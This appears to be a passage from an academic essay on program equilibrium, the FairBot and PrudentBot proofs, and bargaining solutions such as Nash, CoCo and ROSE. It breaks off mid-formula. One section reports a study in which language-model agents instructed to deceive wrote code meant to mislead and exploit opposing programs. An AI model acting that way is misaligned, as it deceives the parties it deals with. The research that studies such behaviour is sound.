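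The gap remains when there are more defectors. If a fraction f of the population defects, a cooperator earns (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f on average and a defector earns 2(1 − f), which is exactly 1 more. As long as f is less than one half, the cooperators would still be worse off if they all switched to defecting, because everyone would then get 0. Each cooperator takes its own decision as evidence about what the other cooperators will do, so it continues to cooperate. But if agents with higher payoffs have more offspring, defectors will gradually take over.

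Dai found the result strange, but he did not conclude that the cooperators' decision theory must be wrong. The CDT agent would have good reason to avoid becoming a cooperator, handing its decisions to one, or accidentally becoming correlated with the cooperators. It is also unclear how people can tell whether they are in the cooperators' position or the CDT agent's.

The CDT agent earns more because its choice is independent of the others' choices. An EDT agent that knew its own choice was independent would also defect and earn 2. But the cooperators cannot make themselves independent as a group. If they could identify the defector, they could protect themselves by refusing to cooperate with it. A similarity score might let them identify it, but the defector would have an incentive to fake a high score, and the language models that cooperated on the basis of coin tosses would have been easy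 to fool. A cooperator that could read the other agent's program would not have to rely on a score.

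## Cooperation between agents that read each other's programs

A defector can exploit agents that cooperate with anyone who seems similar to them. Cooperators would be safer if they could see how others make decisions. The philosopher David Gauthier relied on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he compared straightforward maximisers with constrained maximisers. As Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, a straightforward maximiser does what is best for herself, given what she expects the others to do. A constrained maximiser instead asks what the players would have agreed on if they could have negotiated a binding contract, and does her part as long as she is assured that the others will do theirs.

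Gauthier argued that a self-interested person would choose to be a constrained maximiser. As Sugden points out, the argument works only if people are "translucent" enough to recognise one another's dispositions and if enough of them are constrained maximisers. A simple model of the prisoner's dilemma used so far shows why. Suppose that two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability r, and that both defect if they don't. A straightforward maximiser always defects, but passes for a constrained one with probability s. If a share m of the population are constrained maximisers, a constrained maximiser earns mr − (1 − m)s on average and a straightforward one earns 2ms. Constraint pays if

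m(r − s) > s.

With r = 0.8 and s = 0.2, constrained maximisation is the better strategy when more than a third of the population are constrained maximisers. With r = 0.6 and s = 0.3, it is never the better strategy. Gauthier thought that people are translucent enough in practice, but that is a claim about psychology. A computer program can be completely transparent to anyone who has its source code.

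### The program game

R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard studied players that read each other's programs in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz named the resulting concept "program equilibrium" in 2004. In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action, and the players get the original game's payoffs for those actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, in which neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Players who accept CDT can use this concept, just as they can use similarity scores.

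Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of two charitable funds, each managed by an AI system whose code is public. Each fund has 10,000 dollars to give away. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units and places no value on cleaning the other town's streets. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000 units, and if both fight global warming, each gets 40,000. If only one fights global warming, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. Subtracting 30,000 from each payoff and dividing by 10,000 gives 0, 1, −1 and 2, the payoffs in our prisoner's dilemma.

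The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. When both players submit this program, each gets 1. If one player submits anything else instead, the other's program defects and the player who deviated gets at most 0, so both players submitting this program is an equilibrium.

This equilibrium is fragile. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. The two funds could hardly use identical programs anyway, since each would need code for its own causes. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot and compare a population of such programs to a war between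 incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones to trust. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could decide for itself which programs to trust.

### Proving that the other program cooperates

A player cares about how the other program behaves, not how its author wrote it. Running the other program is the obvious way to find out, but if both programs start by running each other, neither ever produces an answer.

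Barasz and colleagues' FairBot looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with FairBot, instead of running that program. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proof must use the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

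FairBot's behavior against itself is less obvious. Each copy cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 determines which outcome occurs. Let C be any statement, and let □C mean "PA can prove C". By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove □C → C ("if C is provable, then C is true"), then PA can prove C.

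Now let C be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. The derivation takes three lines:

1. C ↔ □C. FairBot cooperates exactly when PA can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and here the opponent is FairBot.
2. □C → C. This is one half of line 1, and PA can prove it by analysing FairBot's code.
3. C. This follows from line 2 by Löb's theorem.

PA can therefore prove that FairBot cooperates with itself. Each copy finds a proof, and both cooperate.

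Löb's theorem requires that PA can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", and PA cannot prove this for every statement C. If C is a contradiction, the sentence amounts to saying that PA never proves a contradiction, which Gödel showed PA cannot prove unless it is inconsistent. PA can prove the sentence when C says that FairBot cooperates, because FairBot's code makes it cooperate if there is a proof that it does.

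The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If PA can prove L, then C." Suppose PA can prove L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so PA can also prove that it can prove L. From these two results, PA can prove C, and C is then true by line 2. So if PA can prove L, then C is true, which is L. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it can prove L. It can then also prove that it can prove L, and from these two results it can prove C.

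The outcome depends on which statement FairBot tries to prove. A program could instead defect if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate. Two copies of this program defect against each other, by the same derivation with "defects" in place of "cooperates". According to Barasz and colleagues, FairBot achieves cooperation because it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates.

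Two versions of FairBot can cooperate even if they are not copies of each other. Let A be the statement that the first version cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Their code gives □A → B and □B → A. If PA can prove "A and B", it can prove each separately, so both are true. Löb's theorem applied to "A and B" then shows that both versions cooperate. They can be written in different programming languages, and can even search for proofs in different formal systems if these share a suitable core. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that FairBot cooperates with itself. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, Duclaux and colleagues have since used a computer to check cooperation of this kind.

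FairBot is also in equilibrium with itself. Any program that gets FairBot to cooperate must cooperate too, and so earns 1. Any other program faces a defector and earns at most 0.

### A program that does not reward blind trust

FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and earns 1 when it could have earned 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. A program that cooperates with everyone also cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

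PrudentBot needs a theory stronger than PA for its second test. For example, FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, but PA cannot prove that FairBot defects. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, so to show that it has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, it would have to prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the axiom that PA is consistent. With this axiom it can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and the argument from Löb's theorem then leads PrudentBot and FairBot to cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates with itself.

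The following table gives the payoff of the program on the left against each of four opponents in our game:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Barasz and colleagues reject the view that FairBot deserves credit for treating a trusting partner well, arguing that this view treats programs too much like people. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make her ill enough to need hospital care, where it might spread further, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, yet nobody thinks she owes it a few infections in return. If the virus could predict her behaviour and adapt to it, she might have reason to negotiate.

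PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose a program instead bases its decision only on what PA can prove about how the opponent treats it. If this program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, just as an unconditional cooperator does. The program can't distinguish the two, so it has to cooperate with both.

### Limits on the search for proofs

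FairBot as defined so far is an idealization, since it may have to search infinitely many proofs before concluding that none exists. Critch studied FairBot_k, which searches only proofs up to a length set by k and defects if it finds none. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and two copies of FairBot_k cooperate once k is large enough. For this to work, the proof that FairBot_k cooperates must be short enough for FairBot_k to find. It can be that short because it can describe the search without carrying it out. The proof has to mention k, which takes only a few digits, so its length grows much more slowly than k.

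The search may still take far too long. If a program checks every possible text of a given length, each additional character multiplies the work. There are more than 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and a useful proof would probably be longer. A cleverer search could help with simple programs, but it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. Barasz and colleagues said their theorems show only that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

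### Running the other program

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2019) found a simple way to stop the infinite regress that can arise when two programs run each other. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability e. Otherwise it runs the other program against its own source code and copies the resulting action.

When two such programs play each other, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. The chain ends at each step with probability e, so the probability that it continues beyond n simulations is at most (1 − e)ⁿ. This approaches zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. If e is 0.01, the chain contains 99 simulations on average, and fewer than one in 20,000 chains has more than 1,000. The last program in the chain cooperates without running anything, and each earlier program copies the action of the program it ran,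 so both players' programs cooperate.

Now suppose the other player submits a different program, which cooperates with probability x against Oesterheld's. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)x. The other player's expected payoff is therefore

2[e + (1 − e)x] − x = 2e + (1 − 2e)x.

A constant defector has x = 0 and earns 2e. If e is less than one half, the other player's payoff rises with x and reaches 1 at x = 1, so the other player does best with a program that always cooperates against Oesterheld's. Two copies of Oesterheld's program are therefore in equilibrium. The program is slightly exploitable, since it loses e on average to a constant defector. With e = 0.01, the defector gains 0.02 on average and the program loses 0.01. A smaller e would reduce this loss but make the chains of simulations longer.

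Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program game has only one round, but the chain of simulations takes the place of earlier rounds. Oesterheld used the same method to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for a single round.

Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs that use proofs can cooperate with programs that use simulation. When FairBot meets the simulating program, the simulating program either cooperates at once or copies FairBot. If there were a proof that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot would cooperate, and so the simulating program would too. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. This avoids CliqueBot's main weakness, which was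 that players had to agree on a method in advance.

### Which agreements programs can sustain

All the programs described so far aim at mutual cooperation, but program games have many other equilibria. Tennenholtz characterised them in a folk theorem, a name taken from similar results about repeated games. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. The players could produce it by choosing their strategies independently, and each player gets at least her minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on her if she responds as well as she can. Tennenholtz restricts the available programs to avoid problems with programs that never halt.

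In our prisoner's dilemma, each player's minimax payoff is 0, since she can guarantee herself 0 by defecting and the other player can hold her to 0 by defecting too. The theorem therefore allows every Pareto optimal agreement on the line from (0, 1.5) through (1, 1) to (1.5, 0), as well as many worse outcomes, including mutual defection. For example, both players could submit a text that tells player 1's program always to cooperate and player 2's program to cooperate 60 per cent of the time, and tells either program to defect if the other player's text is different. This produces the same uneven agreement as in the earlier example of correlated beliefs, with 0.2 for player 1 and 1.4 for player 2. Although the agreement favours player 2, player 1 cannot gain by submitting a different program, because it would earn her at most 0.

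She could instead submit a text with the roles reversed. If player 2 also submits his favourite text, each program detects the mismatch and defects, and both players get 0. Reading each other's programs makes cooperation possible, but the players still need to agree on how to divide the gains.

The programs in this example are as fragile as CliqueBot. Cooper and colleagues asked whether programs that run their opponents can sustain the same range of outcomes. Oesterheld's original method is too limited to do this, because each program receives only its opponent's action from one step earlier. With three players, the method might also never finish. If every program usually ran both of the others, the number of simulations would tend to double at each level, and with e = 0.01 the process would have only about a 1 per cent chance of ever finishing.

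Programs that simulate each other can avoid doing so forever if each chooses in advance how deep its simulations may go. A program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first that is smaller than e. If the count is zero, it makes its opening move. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs on shortened versions of the sequence, which give them smaller counts, and responds to what they did. The counts shrink with each level of simulation, so the process must end.

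If all the programs read the same random sequence, this method yields a full folk theorem. It can sustain any feasible combination of payoffs that gives every player more than her minimax payoff, including combinations that require the players to coordinate their random choices. If each program reads its own random sequence, the method can sustain fewer outcomes in some games.

Cooper and colleagues demonstrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone takes 14, and the others get nothing. Any two pirates can prevent this by both hiring a lawyer, who enforces a split of 9 each, but one pirate can't afford the lawyer alone. Suppose the first pirate's program uses a random number to defect three-quarters of the time. The other two programs simulate it with random numbers of their own, so each detects the defection at most three-quarters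 of the time, and not always together. Often only one of them tries to hire the lawyer. The defector then averages at least 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. If the others punish him by defecting instead of hiring the lawyer, he still averages about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that only simulate their opponents cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness, provided that no program punishes others by running forever. This limit does not apply to games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions. In our prisoner's dilemma, simulating programs can therefore sustain every agreement on the line except its two ends, where one player gets exactly 0. Simulation is a more robust way to read programs, but it does not help select among these agreements.

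No program does best against every opponent because, as Barasz and colleagues observe, for any program X there could be another that cooperates with everything except X. They also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot. They don't expect anyone to meet a TrollBot in practice, and think PrudentBot may be good enough for the opponents that are likely to arise. But players with different interests might have good reason to submit programs that reward some features of other programs and punish others, to press for a better deal.

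Barasz and colleagues listed bargaining in other games among their open problems. In those games, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot leave players with a coordination or bargaining problem but provide no way to solve it. The problem is harder with more players. For example, three agents who know one another's source code might have to divide a prize that they lose unless a majority agrees on the split, and any two of them could join forces against the third.

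Slepnev's warning about "a zoo of solutions" goes back to this work. In the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, he recalled giving it several months before the paper on FairBot and PrudentBot came out, when everyone else was excited. Years later, he thought events had proved him right. The folk theorem supports him for program games, but it leaves open whether some further principle could choose among the equilibria.

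### Language models that read and write programs

The theory assumes that someone submits suitable programs. It barely covers how an agent would learn to write one or how it should reason about the programs it reads. Conitzer and Oesterheld regard this as a gap, and would like to see a learning system discover for itself that it can use something like Oesterheld's program. Language models can read and write code, so researchers can now test what such agents do.

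Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can predict how a program will behave. They took 239 programs from a public library, each written to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each program, a model had to predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran each program to find the correct answer.

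When asked to reason step by step, ten ordinary models answered correctly about 75 to 87 per cent of the time. Without that instruction, their accuracy ranged from 40 to 82 per cent. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored about 88 per cent. It still scored 84 per cent after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not simply recognising famous strategies by their names. The models did worse on programs that make random choices.

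This test is much easier than FairBot's task. The opponent always cooperates, so a correct answer does not show whether a program would defend itself against a defector. The programs also respond to earlier moves instead of reading their opponent's code, so FairBot's difficulty, which comes from programs trying to predict each other, does not arise.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each agent wrote a program, and the two programs received each other's code and played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each agent could read the code its opponent had just used and see how the rounds had gone.

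One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one player defected. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for every coin of her own colour she collects, and loses 2 whenever the other player takes one of them. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their own score, told others to do so without deceiving or exploiting their opponent, and allowed a third group to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

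The instructions affected what the agents wrote. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found that the cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they made much use of code designed to mislead. All three kinds of agent scored best against cooperative opponents, but their advantage was moderate, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

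The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, because the agents found that variants of tit for tat worked nearly as well as anything else and were hard to exploit. The agents kept responding to each other, but mostly by rewriting their programs between stages. The judge classed only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one.

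Repeated play limits what the experiment can show about program equilibrium. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a program can base its move only on the other program's code. Here the programs could reward and punish each other over ten rounds, and their authors could do the same over ten stages, so repetition alone could sustain cooperation. A version with one stage and one round would better test whether language models can write a program like FairBot. In an earlier study that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite, learning agents that could see each other's policies did not settle on cooperation.

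Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to simulate a population that starts with equal numbers of the three kinds of agent, and in which kinds that score above average become more common. In the Coin Game, the score-maximising agents took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe these results as approximate program equilibria, but the simulation compares only three sets of instructions given to one model. In a true program equilibrium, no player can gain by submitting any other program.

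## Bargaining solutions and the effect of threats

Players who read each other's programs can sustain almost any agreement on the line from (0, 1.5) to (1.5, 0), so they need a bargaining solution, a rule for choosing among these agreements. If players knew they all used the same solution, they could write matching programs or set a merged agent's weights without haggling.

The prisoner's dilemma used so far is a poor test of such rules because it is symmetric, and the well-known rules all pick (1, 1). A more useful example is asymmetric. Two players can reach any pair of utilities in which player 1 gets at most 10, player 2 gets at most 5, and the two add up to at most 10. If they fail to agree, both get 0. The Pareto optimal agreements run from (5, 5), the best for player 2, to (10, 0), the best for player 1.

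### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

The best-known solution comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which lists four conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. The outcome must be Pareto optimal. If the problem is the same for both players, they must gain equally. Changing the units of a player's utility must not change the agreement. Finally, if the players would settle on a certain agreement, they must still settle on it when some of the other possible agreements are removed. Game theorists call this last condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

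Only one rule meets all these conditions. If d1 and d2 are the players' utilities at the disagreement point, the players should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains,

(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2).

In the example, this product is u1 × u2. On the line where the utilities add up to 10, it is largest at (5, 5), so (5, 5) is the Nash solution.

The conditions allow only (5, 5) in this example. Suppose player 2 could also get more than 5, so that the players could divide 10 units in any way. This larger problem is symmetric, so its solution must be (5, 5). Removing the agreements that give player 2 more than 5 leaves (5, 5) available, so it must still be the solution. To prove the general case, Nash first rescales the utilities so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No available pair can then add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that pair and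 (1, 1) would have a larger product. The set therefore fits inside a symmetric one, and the same argument applies.

Maximizing the product also works when strangers have no common unit of utility. Doubling all of player 1's numbers doubles every product, so the same agreement still has the largest one. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack can swap nine objects but have no money. In the swap with the largest product, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. He gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, but this doesn't mean that Bill did better, since their units are unrelated. If the numbers were dollars and the two could pay each other, they would give each object to whoever valued it more, for a total gain of 18 dollars, and the Nash solution would give each of them 9.

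The independence condition is the controversial one. In the example, player 1 can ask for as much as 10 and player 2 for no more than 5, yet they reach the same agreement as if both could ask for 10. In a real negotiation, player 1 might reasonably point out how much more she is giving up than player 2. Nash defended the condition by arguing that if two rational people would consider an agreement fair with every option open, they should also be willing to rule out some of the other options in advance.

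Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. Let m1 and m2 be the most that each player could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto optimal agreement at which

(u1 − d1)/(m1 − d1) = (u2 − d2)/(m2 − d2).

Each player thus receives the same fraction of their maximum possible gain. In the example, m1 is 10 and m2 is 5, so player 1 must get twice as much as player 2, and the solution is about (6.67, 3.33).

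The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution replaces independence with monotonicity, which requires that a player never lose because the options have improved for that player. The Nash solution can violate this condition. Suppose the players discover a new agreement worth (10, 4) and can also use lotteries between it and the old ones. For any given utility of player 1, player 2 can now get at least as much as before, and often more. Yet the Nash solution moves from (5, 5) to (10, 4), so player 2 loses one unit. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from (6.67, 3.33) to about (8.57, 4.29), so both players gain. Each rule lacks a property that the other has, and two players who prefer different rules may fail to agree.

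### What a threat is worth

Both solutions depend on the disagreement point, so a player who can change that point can change the outcome. Suppose player 1 can credibly threaten to reduce player 2's payoff by 4 units, without reducing her own, if they fail to agree. The disagreement point moves to (0, −4). The Nash solution now maximises u1 × (u2 + 4), which gives (7, 3). Player 2 gets 2 units less than without the threat, even though player 1 never carries it out. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also moves, but by less, to about (7.37, 2.63).

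As long as the Nash solution falls on the sloping part of the line, it splits the gain over the disagreement point equally, so player 1 gets

5 + (d1 − d2)/2.

A threat therefore gains player 1 half the harm it would do to player 2, minus half the harm it would do to her. If carrying it out would make her lose 3 units and him 4, the solution is (5.5, 4.5). If they would both lose 4, she gains nothing. In this example, a threat by player 2 alone would be useless because (5, 5) is already the best he can get. But if player 1 threatens him with a loss of 4, an equal threat in return brings the outcome back from (7, 3) to (5, 5), so he has reason to prepare one.

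Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to situations where players can make threats. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, describe the method in two steps. First, each player chooses a strategy to use if they fail to agree, and the payoffs from these strategies become the disagreement point. The players then apply the Nash solution using that point. Each player anticipates the second step, so each picks the threat that will most improve the final division in their own favor.

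If the players can pay each other, player 1 wants d1 − d2 to be as large as possible and player 2 wants it to be as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a game has a value, an amount that player 1 can guarantee herself on average and player 2 can prevent her from exceeding. Optimal threats therefore lead to a definite division, and the players don't need to argue about the disagreement point.

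But the theory assumes that players can commit to their threats and that their targets will give in. If player 1 can foresee that player 2 will apply the Nash solution to any disagreement point she creates, she has reason to prepare threats, the more severe the better. If he can foresee this, he has reason to adopt a policy of ignoring threats. He could treat (0, 0) as the disagreement point whatever she announces, and refuse anything less than 5. A threat would then gain her nothing, and if preparing it took any resources, she would be better off without it.

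But player 1 can reason the same way and adopt a policy of carrying out the threat no matter what she foresees. The game then has two equilibria, as in Wei Dai's game of cheating and punishing, one in which player 2 gives in and one in which player 1 makes no threats. If each player holds out for the equilibrium they prefer, they end up at (0, −4). Each therefore has a motive to commit before the other does.

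### The cooperative-competitive value

Utility is transferable if the players can pay each other and every dollar is worth the same to each of them. Kalai and Kalai point out that in two-player games with transferable utility, Nash's solution with optimal threats agrees with solutions that several other game theorists reached in different ways. One of these starts from the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, so the choice between that rule and Nash's doesn't matter in these games. Kalai and Kalai call the common solution the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, and give a simple formula for it.

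They split the game into two parts. If the players' payoffs are U1 and U2, then

U1 = ½(U1 + U2) + ½(U1 − U2)

U2 = ½(U1 + U2) + ½(U2 − U1).

The first term is the same for both players, so on its own it would be a common-payoff game. The second terms add up to zero, so on their own they would be a zero-sum game. Player 1's CoCo value is half the highest total the players can reach together, plus the value to her of the zero-sum game over half the difference in payoffs:

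½ max(U1 + U2) + val[½(U1 − U2)].

Kalai and Kalai's example has two hot-dog sellers who each choose between the airport, where 40 people a day want a hot dog, and the beach, where 100 do. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Seller 1 makes a profit of 1 dollar per hot dog and seller 2 makes 2 dollars:

| | Seller 2 at the airport | Seller 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
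| Seller 1 at the airport | (20, 40) | (40, 200) |
| Seller 1 at the beach | (100, 80) | (50, 100) |

The sellers earn the highest total profit, $240, when seller 1 goes to the airport and the more efficient seller 2 has the beach to himself. In the zero-sum game, both go to the beach, where half the difference in their profits is $25 in seller 2's favour. The CoCo value is therefore $120 − $25 = $95 for seller 1 and $120 + $25 = $145 for seller 2. To reach these payoffs, they choose the locations that earn $240, and seller 2 pays seller 1 $55. The payment depends on what they would earn if they competed at the beach, even though they never do.

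Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. The players must reach the highest total. A fixed bonus for one player must raise that player's value by the same amount and leave the other's alone. If one player always does better than the other, that player's value must be at least as high as the other's. An option that only duplicates a mixture of other options must make no difference. Finally, giving a player more options must never lower that player's value. (A sixth axiom extends this last requirement to information, for games in which players know different things.)

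The proof relies heavily on the axiom about extra options. Suppose the CoCo value of a game is (0, 0). Player 1's best strategy in the zero-sum game then guarantees her at least as much as player 2 gets. Suppose this is her only option, and player 2 has an extra option that gives both players 0. She never does worse than he does, and they can still reach a total of 0, so her value must be at least 0. Giving her back her other options can't lower it. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so both values must be exactly 0.

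Kalai and Kalai defend that axiom with a story about two neighbours who share a lawn. If one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither waters it, or both do, they get nothing. The CoCo value is (3, 3), so one waters and the other pays 2. Now suppose neighbour 2's sprinkler is broken. The CoCo value is still (3, 3), even though neighbour 1 would water the lawn without being paid, for a payoff of 1. If neighbour 2 could get 5 without paying, each neighbour would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. Kalai and Kalai grant that this solution would seem wrong if neighbour 1 owned the lawn and neighbour 2 merely liked looking at it, since neighbour 2 would be paying neighbour 1 to water her own grass.

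The CoCo value also depends on how much carrying out a threat would hurt the player who makes it. In another of their examples, player 1 chooses between an outcome of (2, 2) and one of (2, 0), and player 2 has no choice. She can hurt him without losing anything herself, and the CoCo value is (3, 1). If the second outcome is (−100, 0) instead, she would lose far more than he would, and the CoCo value is (2, 2). A popular alternative, which depends only on what each player could guarantee alone, gives (3, 1) in both cases, so in the second it rewards a threat that nobody should believe.

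### From two players to many

A third well-known solution, the Shapley value, divides the earnings of a group. Imagine that the members join one at a time in random order, and that each receives the amount by which they raise what the group can earn. A member's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. In a game with n players, player i gets

Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

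where the sum runs over all groups S that do not include i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is what it can earn. Suppose one person owns a machine that can earn 60 dollars, and either of two workers can operate it. The owner adds 60 dollars unless she is the first to join, so her value is two-thirds of 60, which is 40 dollars. A worker adds 60 only by joining second, directly after the owner. That happens in one order out of six, so each worker gets 10.

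In most games, what a group can earn depends on what everyone outside it does. One approach, suggested by the CoCo value, is to treat the group as one player and everyone else as another, and have them play the zero-sum game over the difference in their total payoffs. With two players, the Shapley formula then gives the CoCo value exactly. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, provide axioms for the version with any number of players and describe it as a measure of each player's strategic position, including the ability to make threats. *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) interprets their result to mean that a group's worth is half the difference between the total all players could earn together and the threat power of everyone outside the group.

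*Unifying Bargaining*, a series of forum posts by the pseudonymous author Diffractor, claims to prove that the CoCo, Shapley and Nash solutions are special cases of one general solution. It reduces to the Shapley value when the earnings of every group are fixed, to the CoCo value when players have strategies and can pay each other, and to the Nash solution when they cannot pay each other but have a fixed disagreement point.

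Diffractor connects the CoCo value to the Nash solution through an imaginary currency. Near any Pareto optimal outcome, there is a rate at which the players can trade one's utility for the other's. Diffractor treats this as an exchange rate, converts both utilities into the currency, computes the CoCo value and converts the result back into utilities. For most outcomes, the result differs from the starting point, and the general solution is an outcome for which the two are the same.

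In the division problem, the exchange rate on the sloping part of the line is one for one. The CoCo value is (5, 5) whether it is computed from (6, 4) or from (5, 5), so (6, 4) fails the test and (5, 5) passes. With the disagreement point at (0, −4), only (7, 3) passes. The points (5, 5) and (7, 3) are the two Nash solutions found above. The exchange rates are also the weights on the players' utilities that Harsanyi's theorem does not determine, so a merged agent could take its weights from this procedure.

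Diffractor then found that John Harsanyi had reached the same solution in 1963 while extending Nash's theory to many players. Diffractor also proved that the two definitions match. Harsanyi wrote that games with more than two players may have several such solutions, but Diffractor could not find an example in his work.

### Which property to give up

Diffractor nevertheless argues against this solution because it rewards players for inventing ways to hurt one another. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a later post in the series, gives the example of a player who gains an option that she doesn't care about but that the other player would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid. Under the CoCo value, she is entitled to 500 dollars for not using it.

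One reader saw no real problem here, arguing that people recoil from such threats partly out of empathy, which their utility functions should already include, and partly because morality reflects existing bargains that nobody wants to reopen. Neither point helps a person dealing with a paperclip maximiser, which has no empathy and has never struck a bargain with anyone.

A bargaining solution that doesn't reward threats must violate at least one of Kalai and Kalai's axioms. Diffractor rejects the axiom that extra options never hurt a player, and illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If a driver's car has no steering wheel, through no fault of her own, any sensible opponent will swerve. If her car has one, the opponent can demand that she swerve some of the time. By the same reasoning, someone might pay a player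 who cannot help doing harm unless she is paid, but not a player who has chosen to threaten that harm.

Diffractor first suggested that the disagreement point should be what the players would really do if bargaining failed. Each player's fallback strategy would have to be a best reply to the other's, perhaps using a shared random signal, and the players would split the remaining gains equally. This rules out threats that a player would regret carrying out. However, a game usually has many such fallbacks, some much better for one player than for the other, so the players would have to bargain over which to use.

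A commenter also thought that this reasoning does not suit UDT or FDT agents. Such an agent may gain by adopting a harsh policy for when talks fail, even if carrying it out would hurt the agent itself. The commenter would have preferred the disagreement point to be what actually happens when talks fail, but players who always agree never find out what that is.

### How the ROSE value works

Diffractor's next proposal was the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". Like the CoCo value, it assumes at first that players can pay each other. A coin toss decides which of two players moves first. That player commits to a strategy, knowing that the other will otherwise make the reply that is best for himself. She can then pay him just enough to make the reply that gives the highest total instead. The most she can keep in this way is

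S1 = max over s of [max over t of (U1 + U2) − max over t of U2],

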